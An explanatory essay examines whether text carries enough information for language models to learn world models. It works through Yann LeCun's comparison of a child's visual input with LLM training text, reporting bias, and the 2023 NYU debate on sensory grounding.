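# Does text carry too little information to build a world model?

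## What language models learn from and what a world model is

A large language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text, and AI researchers disagree about whether a system can learn how the world works from text alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks it can. He calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network that predicts text well enough acquires a usable model of what the text describes. Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks it cannot. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. Melanie Mitchell presents both statements in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, along with a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether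 some text-only model could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Predicting the next token

Text reaches a language model as a sequence of tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 if $p$ was 1/2, 3 if it was 1/8, and about 10 if it was 1/1000. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats this over a great deal of text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) lists the training data of several small open models, including 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and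 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

An example from Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis, which Jacob Andreas uses in *Language Models as World Models* (2024), shows how much predicting the next word can require. Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet proposes a top. Penny objects that Jack already has a top, then says, "He will". Grammar permits thousands of continuations, but a sensible one depends on who owns what and on how people feel about getting the same present twice. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, continued with "get a top", after which Janet announced that she would get Jack a top. The continuation stays on the subject and picks the right person to speak next, but it makes no sense. Later models handle the passage easily. Andreas asks whether they do so using very good statistics of word order or some representation of Janet, Jack and the top.

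Next-token prediction is one case of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its own input. Nobody has to label anything, because the data already contain the answer, whether that is the next word of a sentence, a blanked-out patch of a photograph or the next second of a video. LeCun is a strong advocate of the method, so the two camps agree on self-supervision and disagree about what to apply it to, and in what form. In slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, grants that generating the missing part "works great for text" but holds that it fails for video and other continuous, noisy signals. (LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of the missing part instead.)

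After this first stage, developers usually train a model further on example conversations and with rewards for good answers. Many current models also learn from images, so the clearest test cases for the dispute are text-only models, whose training data contain no images, audio or video.

### Bits, entropy and redundancy

Much of the argument is about numbers of bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and eight bits make a byte. Computers commonly store an English character in one byte, so a novel of 500,000 characters takes up four million raw bits. Most of those are avoidable. After a *q* the next letter is nearly always *u*, and it is wasteful to store that *u* in full. Entropy is the average number of bits per symbol that stay unpredictable once a predictor has used every regularity there is. For a single choice among alternatives with probabilities $p_i$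 it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, so a good code can shrink a record of 1,000 tosses from 1,000 bits to about 470. Redundancy is the share of bits that the code removes, here 53 percent.

In a language, the probability of the next character depends on everything that came before, and nobody can write all these probabilities down. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon (1951) used people as predictors instead, since anyone who speaks a language knows its statistics without being able to state them. Shannon's subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, learning the right answer after each miss. The subject guessed 89 of the 129 characters in one passage correctly, or 69 percent, and made most of the errors at the beginnings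 of words and syllables.

Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash and pointed out that the dashed version contains as much information as the original, since an exact double of the subject would make the same guesses and could fill in all the dashes. A good predictor is therefore also a good compressor, because the letters it can guess don't need to be transmitted. Scheibner and colleagues remark that developers now essentially train language models to do well at Shannon's game. The penalty $-\log_2 p$ is the number of bits an efficient code would use for the token that occurred.

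The more context a predictor has, the fewer bits it needs per letter. A choice among 26 equally likely letters takes 4.7 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.14, and knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56. When the subject could see about 100 preceding characters, Shannon's lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits. He concluded that English has an entropy of around one bit per letter and a redundancy of roughly 75 percent. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists somewhat higher values from gambling experiments, data compression and string matching, between 1.25 and 1.77 bits per character.

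Language models can now take the place of the human guesser. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports the probability that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave to each actual next token in 925 stories from Reddit. The average negative log probability was 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits (nats use natural logarithms, and bits use base 2). At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, very close to what Shannon got from people in 1951.

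Figures like this are upper limits, since a better predictor could only lower them. They also depend on how much preceding text the predictor can use. With 100 characters of context, the four models Scheibner and colleagues tested gave estimates within Shannon's bounds. On web pages, the number of bits per character was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, though it seemed to do so in poetry. "About one bit per character" is a fair summary for contexts of a paragraph or so, but is probably too high for long documents.

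The novel of four million raw bits has an entropy of roughly half a million bits, or 60 kilobytes. Anyone who compares text with another signal has to state whether they are counting raw bits or entropy. Neither clearly measures how much a reader could learn, because a page of random letters has more entropy than a page of physics. Researchers have recently proposed other measures, such as epiplexity, to separate learnable structure from randomness.

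### Three senses of "world model"

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that minds carry small working models of reality and use them to try out actions before taking them. AI researchers have since extended the idea in several directions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that there is no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, under limited computing power. It also divides existing work by whether it treats a world model mainly as a way to understand the present situation or mainly as a way to predict. For the dispute about text, it helps to split prediction in two, because forecasting what a camera will see and forecasting what an action will do are different abilities,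 which gives three senses of "world model" in all.

The least demanding meaning of "world model" is situation tracking: the network has internal variables that correspond to the state of whatever its input describes. Andreas gives the example of a text that describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour one into another and mix them. The text never states what each beaker contains afterwards, but a good predictor of the instructions should track the contents, since people don't ask for an empty beaker to be emptied. To test whether small language models do this, Andreas and co-workers trained a probe, a very simple linear function that reads the contents of each beaker off the network's internal activity. The probe was right for about 75 percent of the beakers, only modestly better than the 63 percent achieved by assuming that nothing ever changes. In text adventure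 games, it reached 95 to 97 percent.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, turn this idea into a definition. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data it gives rise to, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns data into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

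$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, or the condition is trivial, since a complicated enough $g$ could do all the work itself. To count as *learned*, the model must also be something that an equally simple function could not have read straight off the input. This matters more than one might expect, because plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social structure. Good performance is not enough either. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues would not want to call that a model of the game. Their definition deliberately leaves out any ability to simulate actions.

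By "world model", people who build video systems more often mean observation prediction, which is predicting what a camera will see next from what it has seen so far. The company World Labs, co-founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, calls such systems renderers. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) explains that they produce what a viewer would see, which is not the same as what is there. For example, a generated drone shot of a city can look flawless from above but stop being coherent as soon as someone tries to drive through the streets.

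In robotics and reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a model that makes action-conditioned predictions. Given an estimate of the current state $s_t$ and a possible action $a_t$, the model supplies a probability for each possible next state, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. An agent can run it forward for several candidate actions and choose among them without trying them all. Learning to predict observations does not guarantee this ability. Someone who has watched barometers for years can predict rain from a falling needle, but may never learn from watching alone that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, therefore does not count a model that merely generates plausible future video as a world model. LeCun's definition in the Brown slides is stricter still. The slides list video generation systems among the things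 world models should not be, and define a world model as a causal model that takes an observation and an intervention and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation.

People in this dispute often mean different things by "world model". Sutskever's "compressed, abstract, usable representation" is closest to situation tracking, and a successful probe is evidence for it. LeCun wants action-conditioned prediction good enough to plan with. Tracking beakers correctly, however often, would not show that a language model could direct a robot to clear a dinner table. Li and colleagues report seeing heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic World Modeling* that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves an agent's performance,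 so results under the same name are not comparable.

Still, better definitions would not settle the disagreement, partly because the senses of "world model" overlap. "Pour the green beaker into the second" describes an action, and a model that then gets the contents right has predicted the result of that action, though only at the coarse level of words. Andreas has proposed grading models by the questions they can answer, a scale that Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can also work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. The substantive question is how far up this scale a machine can get by learning from text, and with how much physical detail.

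### Three arguments against learning from text

Critics of text-only learning make three arguments. The bandwidth argument is that text has too few bits, compared with vision, to teach a machine how the world works. LeCun supports it by comparing the amount of visual data a small child takes in with the amount of text used to train a language model. The thinness argument is that people put only a small part of what they know into words, so the rest is missing from text. The video-first argument is that machines should acquire most of their knowledge through self-supervised learning from video, with language as a later and smaller addition.

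The bandwidth, thinness and video-first arguments are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways. The bandwidth argument concerns quantity. It needs a further premise connecting the number of bits in a signal to how much a learner can get out of it, and on its own it would lose its force if there were more text. More text does not answer the thinness argument if the additional pages leave out the same things. Browning and LeCun make this kind of argument in their line about the heat death of the universe, where they allow unlimited training and still predict failure. The thinness argument has to establish that what people leave unsaid cannot be inferred from what they write down. The video-first argument recommends a method, and it could be right even if the other two are wrong, because models might just learn faster from video. If the other two are right, it could still be wrong, because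 video might contain something essential that text lacks without anyone knowing how to train a model to extract it.

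## The comparison between a child's visual input and the text on the internet

LeCun supports the bandwidth argument with a calculation he has shown in lectures since at least January 2024. He estimates how many raw bytes of text are used to train a large language model and how many bytes travel from a child's eyes to its brain in the first four years. The child's total was about 50 times larger in the 2024 version, but the two totals are nearly equal in the version he uses now.

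### The 2024 version

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington on 24 January, took 10 trillion tokens as the training data of a large model and two bytes as the size of a token:

$$10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

Ten trillion tokens of text take up 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. They amount to about 7.5 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words a day, and would need about 170,000 years to read them all.

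For the child, LeCun started from 16,000 waking hours, which is 11 hours a day for four years. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about a million fibres each, and he allowed every fibre 10 bytes per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{fibres} \times 10\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

LeCun rounds this down to $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. Dividing by the text total gives 55, which became "50 times more data" on the slide. At 20 megabytes per second, the child takes in as much data as the model's training text in about a million seconds. LeCun's Harvard lecture of 28 March 2024, also called *Objective-Driven AI*, added this as a separate line, giving the time as 300 hours, or less than a month of waking time.

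He gave the same numbers that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that 170,000 years of reading "seems like an enormous amount of knowledge", until one sees that "it's really not that much data".

The data scientist Tho Le copied out a written version. As Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces it, the argument goes beyond the slides in two places. It describes text as "too low bandwidth and too scarce a modality" for learning how the world works, scarce because 10 trillion tokens is nearly all the good text that is publicly available. It also has a reply to the obvious objection that video is repetitive, namely that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. (In Le's copy the text comes to only $10^{13}$ bytes, which would make the ratio 100. The "50 times" in the same copy fits the $2 \times 10^{13}$ on the slides.)

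### The version since 2025

LeCun had changed three of the five inputs by 10 September 2025, when he gave a seminar at New York University. He kept the 16,000 waking hours and the 2 million nerve fibres. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, used 30 trillion tokens, three bytes per token and one byte per second for each nerve fibre:

$$3\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} = 0.9\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

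$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{fibres} \times 1\ \text{byte/s} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

The ratio is now about 1.3, or 1.2 with LeCun's rounding. He dropped "50 times" from the slide but kept the claim that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. He showed the same figures at Brown University on 1 April 2026.

So the ratio fell by a factor of 45. The lower estimate for the eye accounts for a factor of 10. The text accounts for the remaining factor of 4.5, because the number of tokens tripled and the size of a token went from two bytes to three. If only the text had changed, the child's visual input would still be about 13 times as large as the text.

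The extra tokens reflect growth in training sets. Qwen3 8B, for example, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The extra byte per token reflects only how tokens are stored. Two bytes can number 65,536 different tokens, and many recent models have larger vocabularies than that, which may be why LeCun moved to three. He gave no reason on the slides for lowering his estimate of the eye's data rate.

A lead of 1.2 to 1 is too small to mean anything, because small changes in the assumptions erase or reverse it. Thirty-six trillion tokens at three bytes each come to $1.08\times10^{14}$ bytes, almost exactly the child's total. Thirty trillion tokens at four bytes each, which is about right if one counts letters, come to $1.2\times10^{14}$ bytes and put the model ahead. Using a five-year-old instead would put the child ahead again. The numbers show only that the totals are "about the same." Despite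 its headline, The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun put it that way on stage in Paris in July 2026.

LeCun's estimate of the time needed to read the text has also changed, and his figures are not always consistent. At New York University he gave 450,000 years at 12 hours a day, but reading 20 trillion words on that schedule would take about 300,000 years (450,000 is right for eight hours a day). At Brown he gave 400,000 years at nine hours a day, which is correct.

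Journalists have added their own errors. The Decoder combined the old rate of 20 megabytes per second with the new total of $10^{14}$ bytes, which is ten times too low for that rate, and changed 30 trillion tokens to 30 trillion words. On 30 November 2026 the argument was circulating again in a clip that a user had shared on X. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news item whose title means "Yann LeCun: AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence", gives the right figures for the child but says that reading the text would take only "several thousand years". *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun as saying that the optic nerve carries one megabyte per second. That is consistent with the slides if it refers to one eye, since the total of $10^{14}$ bytes requires input from both eyes.

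LeCun's heading for the slide became more assertive as the numerical gap closed. It was "Data bandwidth and volume: LLM vs child" in 2024, "Our world model needs to be trained from sensory inputs" in 2025, and "Why Human-Level AI Requires Real-World Data" in 2026. A drop in the ratio from 50 down to 1 would normally weaken a conclusion that rested on it, so LeCun's confidence probably has other sources. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Daedalus*, discusses the limits of language models at length without mentioning the calculation. In it, LeCun also says he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before he saw how well simple prediction works on text.

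### Other estimates of a person's sensory data

The July 2023 blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* made a similar calculation before LeCun did. It works out how much data a child would have to take in each second to match a language model's training data, which avoids having to guess the eye's bandwidth. Meta trained Llama 65B on 22.4 terabits of text, at 16 bits per token. A three-year-old who is awake 12 hours a day has been awake for about 47 million seconds. Dividing the training data by that time gives 474 kilobits, or 59 kilobytes, per second, so a child who takes in more than that has had more data than the model.

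The same method applied to LeCun's current figures gives a break-even point of about 1.6 megabytes per second, 26 times higher than before, mostly because training sets are larger. His estimate of 2 megabytes per second for visual input is only slightly above that.

The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* arrives at far larger numbers by estimating the data from photoreceptors, the cells in the eye that respond to light. It assumes that 130 million photoreceptors each send ten one-bit signals a second, which makes 162.5 megabytes per second, or 153 petabytes over 30 years (a petabyte is $10^{15}$ bytes). Touch adds about 5 petabytes and hearing less than 0.2. At five bytes per token, the total is nearly 32,000 trillion tokens, which the post describes as a high estimate.

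Commenters objected that the retina discards most of this data before it reaches the optic nerve, and one cited estimates that 1 to 10 megabits per second get through. The original poster then recalculated the total for vision at 10 megabits per second, excluding time asleep, and got 0.78 petabytes, about one two-hundredth of the first figure.

Applied to LeCun's four-year-old, with 57.6 million waking seconds, and to his current text total of $0.9\times10^{14}$ bytes, these rates give very different results:

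| What the estimate counts | Bytes per second | Child's total in bytes | Child's total ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptor signals (forum post) | 162.5 million | $9.4\times10^{15}$ | 104 |
| Nerve fibres at 10 bytes per second (LeCun, 2024) | 20 million | $1.15\times10^{15}$ | 13 |
| Nerve fibres at 1 byte per second (LeCun, 2025 and 2026) | 2 million | $1.15\times10^{14}$ | 1.3 |
| Optic nerves at 10 megabits per second (forum reply) | 1.25 million | $7.2\times10^{13}$ | 0.8 |
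| Optic nerves at 1 megabit per second (forum reply) | 125,000 | $7.2\times10^{12}$ | 0.08 |

LeCun reasonably counts the data at the optic nerve, because a brain can't learn from signals that never reach it, but the flow of information can also be measured at other points. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the senses gather at least a gigabit per second, while a person's behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second. Over the waking hours of a child's first four years, 10 bits per second adds up to 72 megabytes.

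Counting words instead of visual input gives the opposite result to LeCun's. Frank (2023) estimates that a child in a setting with little language hears at least about 6 million words by the age of five, roughly a three-millionth of what a large model reads.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A leading language model learns from about $10^{14}$ bytes of text, which is nearly all the public text there is.
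2. By the age of four, a child has received at least that many bytes through the eyes.
3. Children come to understand the physical world in ways that models trained on text do not.
4. The more raw bytes a learner receives, the more there is for it to learn from.
5. So text has too little in it to teach a machine how the world works, and the machine needs sensory data.

LeCun states the first two premises on the slide and supports the third with examples, such as the ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table without having practised. He assumes the fourth without stating it on the slides.

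LeCun's doubts about language models concern the physical world and acting in it. He told the interviewer Annelies Gamble that "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text", but Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that he does believe in language models for coding and mathematics. A model that proves theorems is therefore not a counterexample to his conclusion.

If the child's visual input contained 50 times as many raw bytes as the text, the hidden premise could explain why the child understood more. It can't explain this if the totals are equal. In that case, if premises 1 to 3 are true, two learners got the same number of raw bytes and came away with different knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that the number of raw bytes is what matters.

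LeCun can answer that the bytes are of different kinds, and that text lacks what the child sees. That may be right, but it is the thinness argument, which needs its own evidence. The difference might also lie in the learner. A child moves around and handles things as well as watching, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Nobody has measured evolution's contribution in bytes, and the forum commenters disagreed about how to count it. One suggested including millions of years of evolution as a kind of pre-training. Another replied that evolution is more like a search for a good architecture and learning rule than a supply of data.

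Two quantitative claims hold even if the child's visual input and the text contain the same number of bytes, and the first is about speed. By LeCun's accounting, reading at 250 words a minute delivers about 19 bytes per second and vision delivers 2 million, so vision is about 100,000 times faster. This is why he says that a child takes in $10^{14}$ bytes in four years, when reading that much would take 400,000 years. The difference in speed explains well why no human could learn about the world mainly by reading, but it matters little for a machine, which doesn't read at 250 words a minute. A model that has processed 400,000 years' worth of reading has read for the equivalent of about 5,000 human lifetimes, and one could as easily cite the figure to show how much text there is.

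LeCun has a stronger case for the other surviving claim, which is about supply. By his estimate, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* summarises an interview in which he said that all the freely available text amounts to about as many bytes as 15,000 hours of video. A year of uploads at that rate is 280 million hours, or more than 17,000 times a four-year-old's waking life. At the optic nerve's 2 megabytes per second, that would be about $2\times10^{18}$ bytes, more than 20,000 times the text. If text is nearly used up and video is not, video still offers far more data, even though one child's visual input and one model's training text contain about the same amount.

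This version still depends on the hidden premise, because the millionth hour of video must contain something useful that the earlier hours didn't. It is also hard to reconcile with the example of the child, who learns from only 16,000 hours, or half an hour's worth of uploads. If that is enough for a good learner, a shortage of sensory data can't be what limits machines. LeCun's slides at Brown list a million hours of video as training data for V-JEPA 2, a video model built on his approach. That is about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and LeCun still says that no robot can clear the table.

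## The view that language records only a thin part of human knowledge

If a child and a language model receive about the same number of bytes but learn different things, LeCun needs an argument about what the bytes contain. He and Jacob Browning had already made one in *AI and the limits of language*, an essay that *Noema* magazine published in August 2022. They were responding to a Google engineer who had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person. They wrote that the underlying problem with such systems is the limited nature of language, and that better AI would not remove it.

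Browning and LeCun reject an old assumption that knowledge consists of true sentences, so that a complete encyclopedia would contain everything anyone could know. Early AI researchers relied on this assumption when they tried to build intelligence out of databases of sentences. Browning and LeCun argue that language is one of several ways to represent the world, and that people represent much of what they know in other ways.

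Despite its line about the heat death of the universe, the essay credits language models with "some genuine understanding", because a model that has to predict the answers to puzzles acquires some skill at solving them. But it describes this understanding as broad and shallow, like a mirror that can reflect almost anything but is only a centimetre thick.

### What words are bad at

Every way of representing a thing leaves something out. According to Browning and LeCun, language is good at describing separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but bad at describing irregular shapes, the motion of objects, the workings of a complicated mechanism and the brushwork of a painting. Reading a score is very different from hearing a recording of the music. Pictures also leave things out, and Browning and LeCun ask what a picture of "Either Picasso or Twombly" would look like.

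Browning and LeCun also call language "very low-bandwidth". They mean that a sentence tells readers little unless they already know what it is about, not that it contains few bytes. For example, the pen in "the box was in the pen" could be a writing pen or a playpen. They cite research on schoolchildren suggesting that knowing about a topic helps readers understand a passage more than general reading strategies do.

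The argument about ambiguity is easier to answer than the one about shapes and movements, because other words can often supply the context, and the essay itself says that language models use them in this way. Text can describe any shape, since a file of coordinates is text. The second argument therefore has to be that people seldom record shapes and movements this way, and that ordinary prose is a poor substitute.

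### Know-how

Being able to explain something is different from being able to do it. Browning and LeCun point out that science students have to work in a laboratory as well as attend lectures, and that people learn to prepare food and medicines largely by imitating someone skilled. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that a language model can list the steps of a trip from New York to Paris. But at some point the steps become muscle movements, such as those needed to get up from a chair, and he thinks nobody can put those into words. He also asked Fridman to imagine a water bottle turned by 90 degrees, which people can do without words.

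The idea that language records only a thin part of human knowledge is older than AI. Jansen and Pooley (2023), in *The Tiny, Grammar-Bound Island*, trace it to the philosopher Susanne Langer, who argued in 1942 that photographs and music carry knowledge that sentences cannot. They also cite the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

Some of the essay's examples no longer hold. Browning and LeCun wrote that a language model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that it could remember only about a paragraph. Later models can do long division and process a whole book at once, so these were limits of 2022 models, not of language. Text also contains many worked examples of long division, because people do it by writing symbols, but it has no comparable record of surfing. The argument from know-how is therefore much stronger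 for bodily skills than for intellectual ones, and LeCun now relies on the physical cases. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

### What people don't bother to write

Some knowledge is easy to put into words, but people leave it out because everyone already has it. Browning and LeCun say that speakers can get by with an imperfect code because they share a nonlinguistic understanding of the situation. LeCun went further on the podcast, saying that people don't need to communicate what is common to them all, so a lot of the underlying reality never gets into text.

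Researchers call the mismatch between the world and descriptions of it "reporting bias". In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured it using word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eyes" were almost 400 times as common as the same phrases with "spleen". In the United States, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled as aeroplanes, but the web pages mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

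Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more, and partly by people's taste for interesting news. They also list facts that they think people hardly ever state because they are either innate or learned before children can talk. Examples are that an object can't be in two places at once, and that nobody can grab something out of reach or walk through a wall.

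Colour is a convenient test because people can easily say what colour a thing is. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had crowdworkers rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with word counts. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word directly before an object's name in 20.3 percent of mentions if the object can be any colour, like a shirt or a car, but in only 5.6 percent if it has one typical colour, like carrots and spinach. The colour word that occurred most often with a one-colour object matched the crowdworkers' answer only 44 percent of the time. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two language models of the period, scored 40 and 43 percent, no better than counting words.

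The same omissions may limit people's knowledge too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the inadequate information about colour in what sighted people say.

### Why more text might not help

Collecting more text does not correct reporting bias, just as interviewing more people does not correct a biased opinion poll. A larger sample reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. If a program estimated the colour of bananas from word counts, a thousand times more text would only make it estimate the wrong ratio more precisely. Jansen and Pooley go further and say that even a model of everything anyone has ever said would cover only part of human intelligence.

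The thinness argument, which claims that language leaves out the important things, could also be false in a world where text was scarce. Suppose people had written only a few thousand books, but these explained everything a person needs to know about how objects behave. The bandwidth argument would look very strong, since a child would take in far more bytes than the books contain, but the thinness argument would still be false.

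The argument holds for any amount of text only if there is knowledge that people never state or imply, or if the learner can't correct for what people choose to mention. Showing that people rarely state a fact isn't enough, because a large enough collection will still contain it many times. If a fraction $q$ of the sentences in a collection state the fact, then $N$ sentences contain $qN$ statements of it, so more text fails to help only when $q$ is zero.

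Image captions provide a partial test of this view. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, use a phrase like "left of" or "under" to say where something in the picture is. That still amounts to about two million captions. They compared 32 versions of a model that learns to match images with captions, trained on between 80 million and two billion pairs. Larger models and more data improved counting, but not performance on spatial relations or on telling "before" from "after". Kamath and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to people's habits of description, which stay the same however many captions one collects.

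They also had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With three standard sets of instructions, at most 2 captions in 100 mentioned what came before or after the scene. When people were asked to include this, 44 in 100 did. The information was easy to express, but people had seen no reason to include it.

This is good evidence that people habitually leave things out and that more of the same data can be a poor remedy, but it is weaker evidence for a permanent limit. Some other researchers blame how such models are trained rather than the captions, and several of the more advanced models in the study did very well. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5 percent on spatial relations, where random guessing gives 25 percent. Google has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the captions or solved the problem another way. All these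 models also learn from images, so the results do not directly show what a text-only model could infer.

### The "yes" side of the 2023 debate

Browning and LeCun made their case in a public debate at New York University on 24 March 2023. The question was whether language models need a connection to the senses and the external environment. According to the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' announcement, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, if they need one and lack it, there are fundamental limits on what they can think, mean and understand. Browning, LeCun and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake answered "yes". David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan answered "no", although Chalmers (2023), in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, granted that a system without senses could not fully understand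 redness or how to ride a bike.

Browning answered, as in the essay, that knowledge from language alone is the wrong kind for a deep understanding of the world. His CV lists a talk, "Yes, Language Models Need Sensory Grounding", at the workshop that followed the debate. LeCun's case also starts from how little language conveys. In his slides from the following January, he wrote that language models have "limited knowledge of the underlying reality" and called models that generate text one token at a time "doomed". On the podcast he said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated as long as it was much richer than what language can express.

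Lake's position is more qualified. He and the psychologist Gregory Murphy wrote that word meanings, for people and machines alike, "must be grounded in perception and action" (quoted in Chalmers 2024, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). But they also accept that models built by the usual engineering methods will be good enough for many applications. They expect a more psychological account of word meaning to help where such models fall short in understanding or producing language. So a text-only model could, on their view, be very useful even if its words meant less than a person's.

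The question NYU chose combines two issues, whether a machine's words mean anything to it and how much it can learn. Stevan Harnad addressed the first in 1990, arguing that a symbol such as "red" means nothing to a machine unless the machine has a sensory connection to red things. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. The thinness argument is about the second issue. A model could correctly predict what happens to a dropped glass even if Harnad were right that its words refer to nothing, and a machine with a cheap camera could connect "red" to red things while knowing almost nothing else. Chalmers treats Browning and LeCun's essay as a version of the view that models without grounding can't really think, and its last paragraphs do support this reading. But Browning and LeCun say they see little use in "semantic gatekeeping" over the word "understanding",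 and LeCun would accept a simulated world, which suggests that he cares mostly about how much there is to learn from it.

### Can a reader infer what writers leave out?

One reply is that other texts state or imply what one text omits. Fridman made this argument to LeCun using the example of knocking over a cup. He said someone would make a joke about it, other people would make a trillion other jokes, and a reader could piece together from all of them that cups fall and mugs break.

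Gordon and Van Durme had already described how this can work. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. The "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only if most trees have branches. Even the green bananas can be informative to a learner that has noticed that people tend to mention what is unusual.

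LeCun agreed that text could teach a model that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers. But he denied that the rest can be inferred from text, and said that most of what babies learn about the world is "just not present in text". He gave no example of a fact that a reader could not recover. When Fridman suggested that sensory data are simply a richer source, LeCun returned to the bandwidth argument, citing the four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours.

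The reply appears to be right about colour, at least. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test with larger text-only models. After seeing five examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM named the typical colour of 82 and 81 percent of the one-colour objects, against 44 percent for word counts. Over the full set of objects, larger versions of both models agreed more closely with people's judgments. GPT-3's agreement with the word counts rose at first and then levelled off as the model grew, while PaLM's fell slightly. Liu and colleagues caution that longer passages may state the colours outright, in which case the models would have needed less inference. Colour is also an unusually easy case because a single word can express it, so success on colour doesn't show that a model can learn from text how hard one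 must bend a carrot to snap it.

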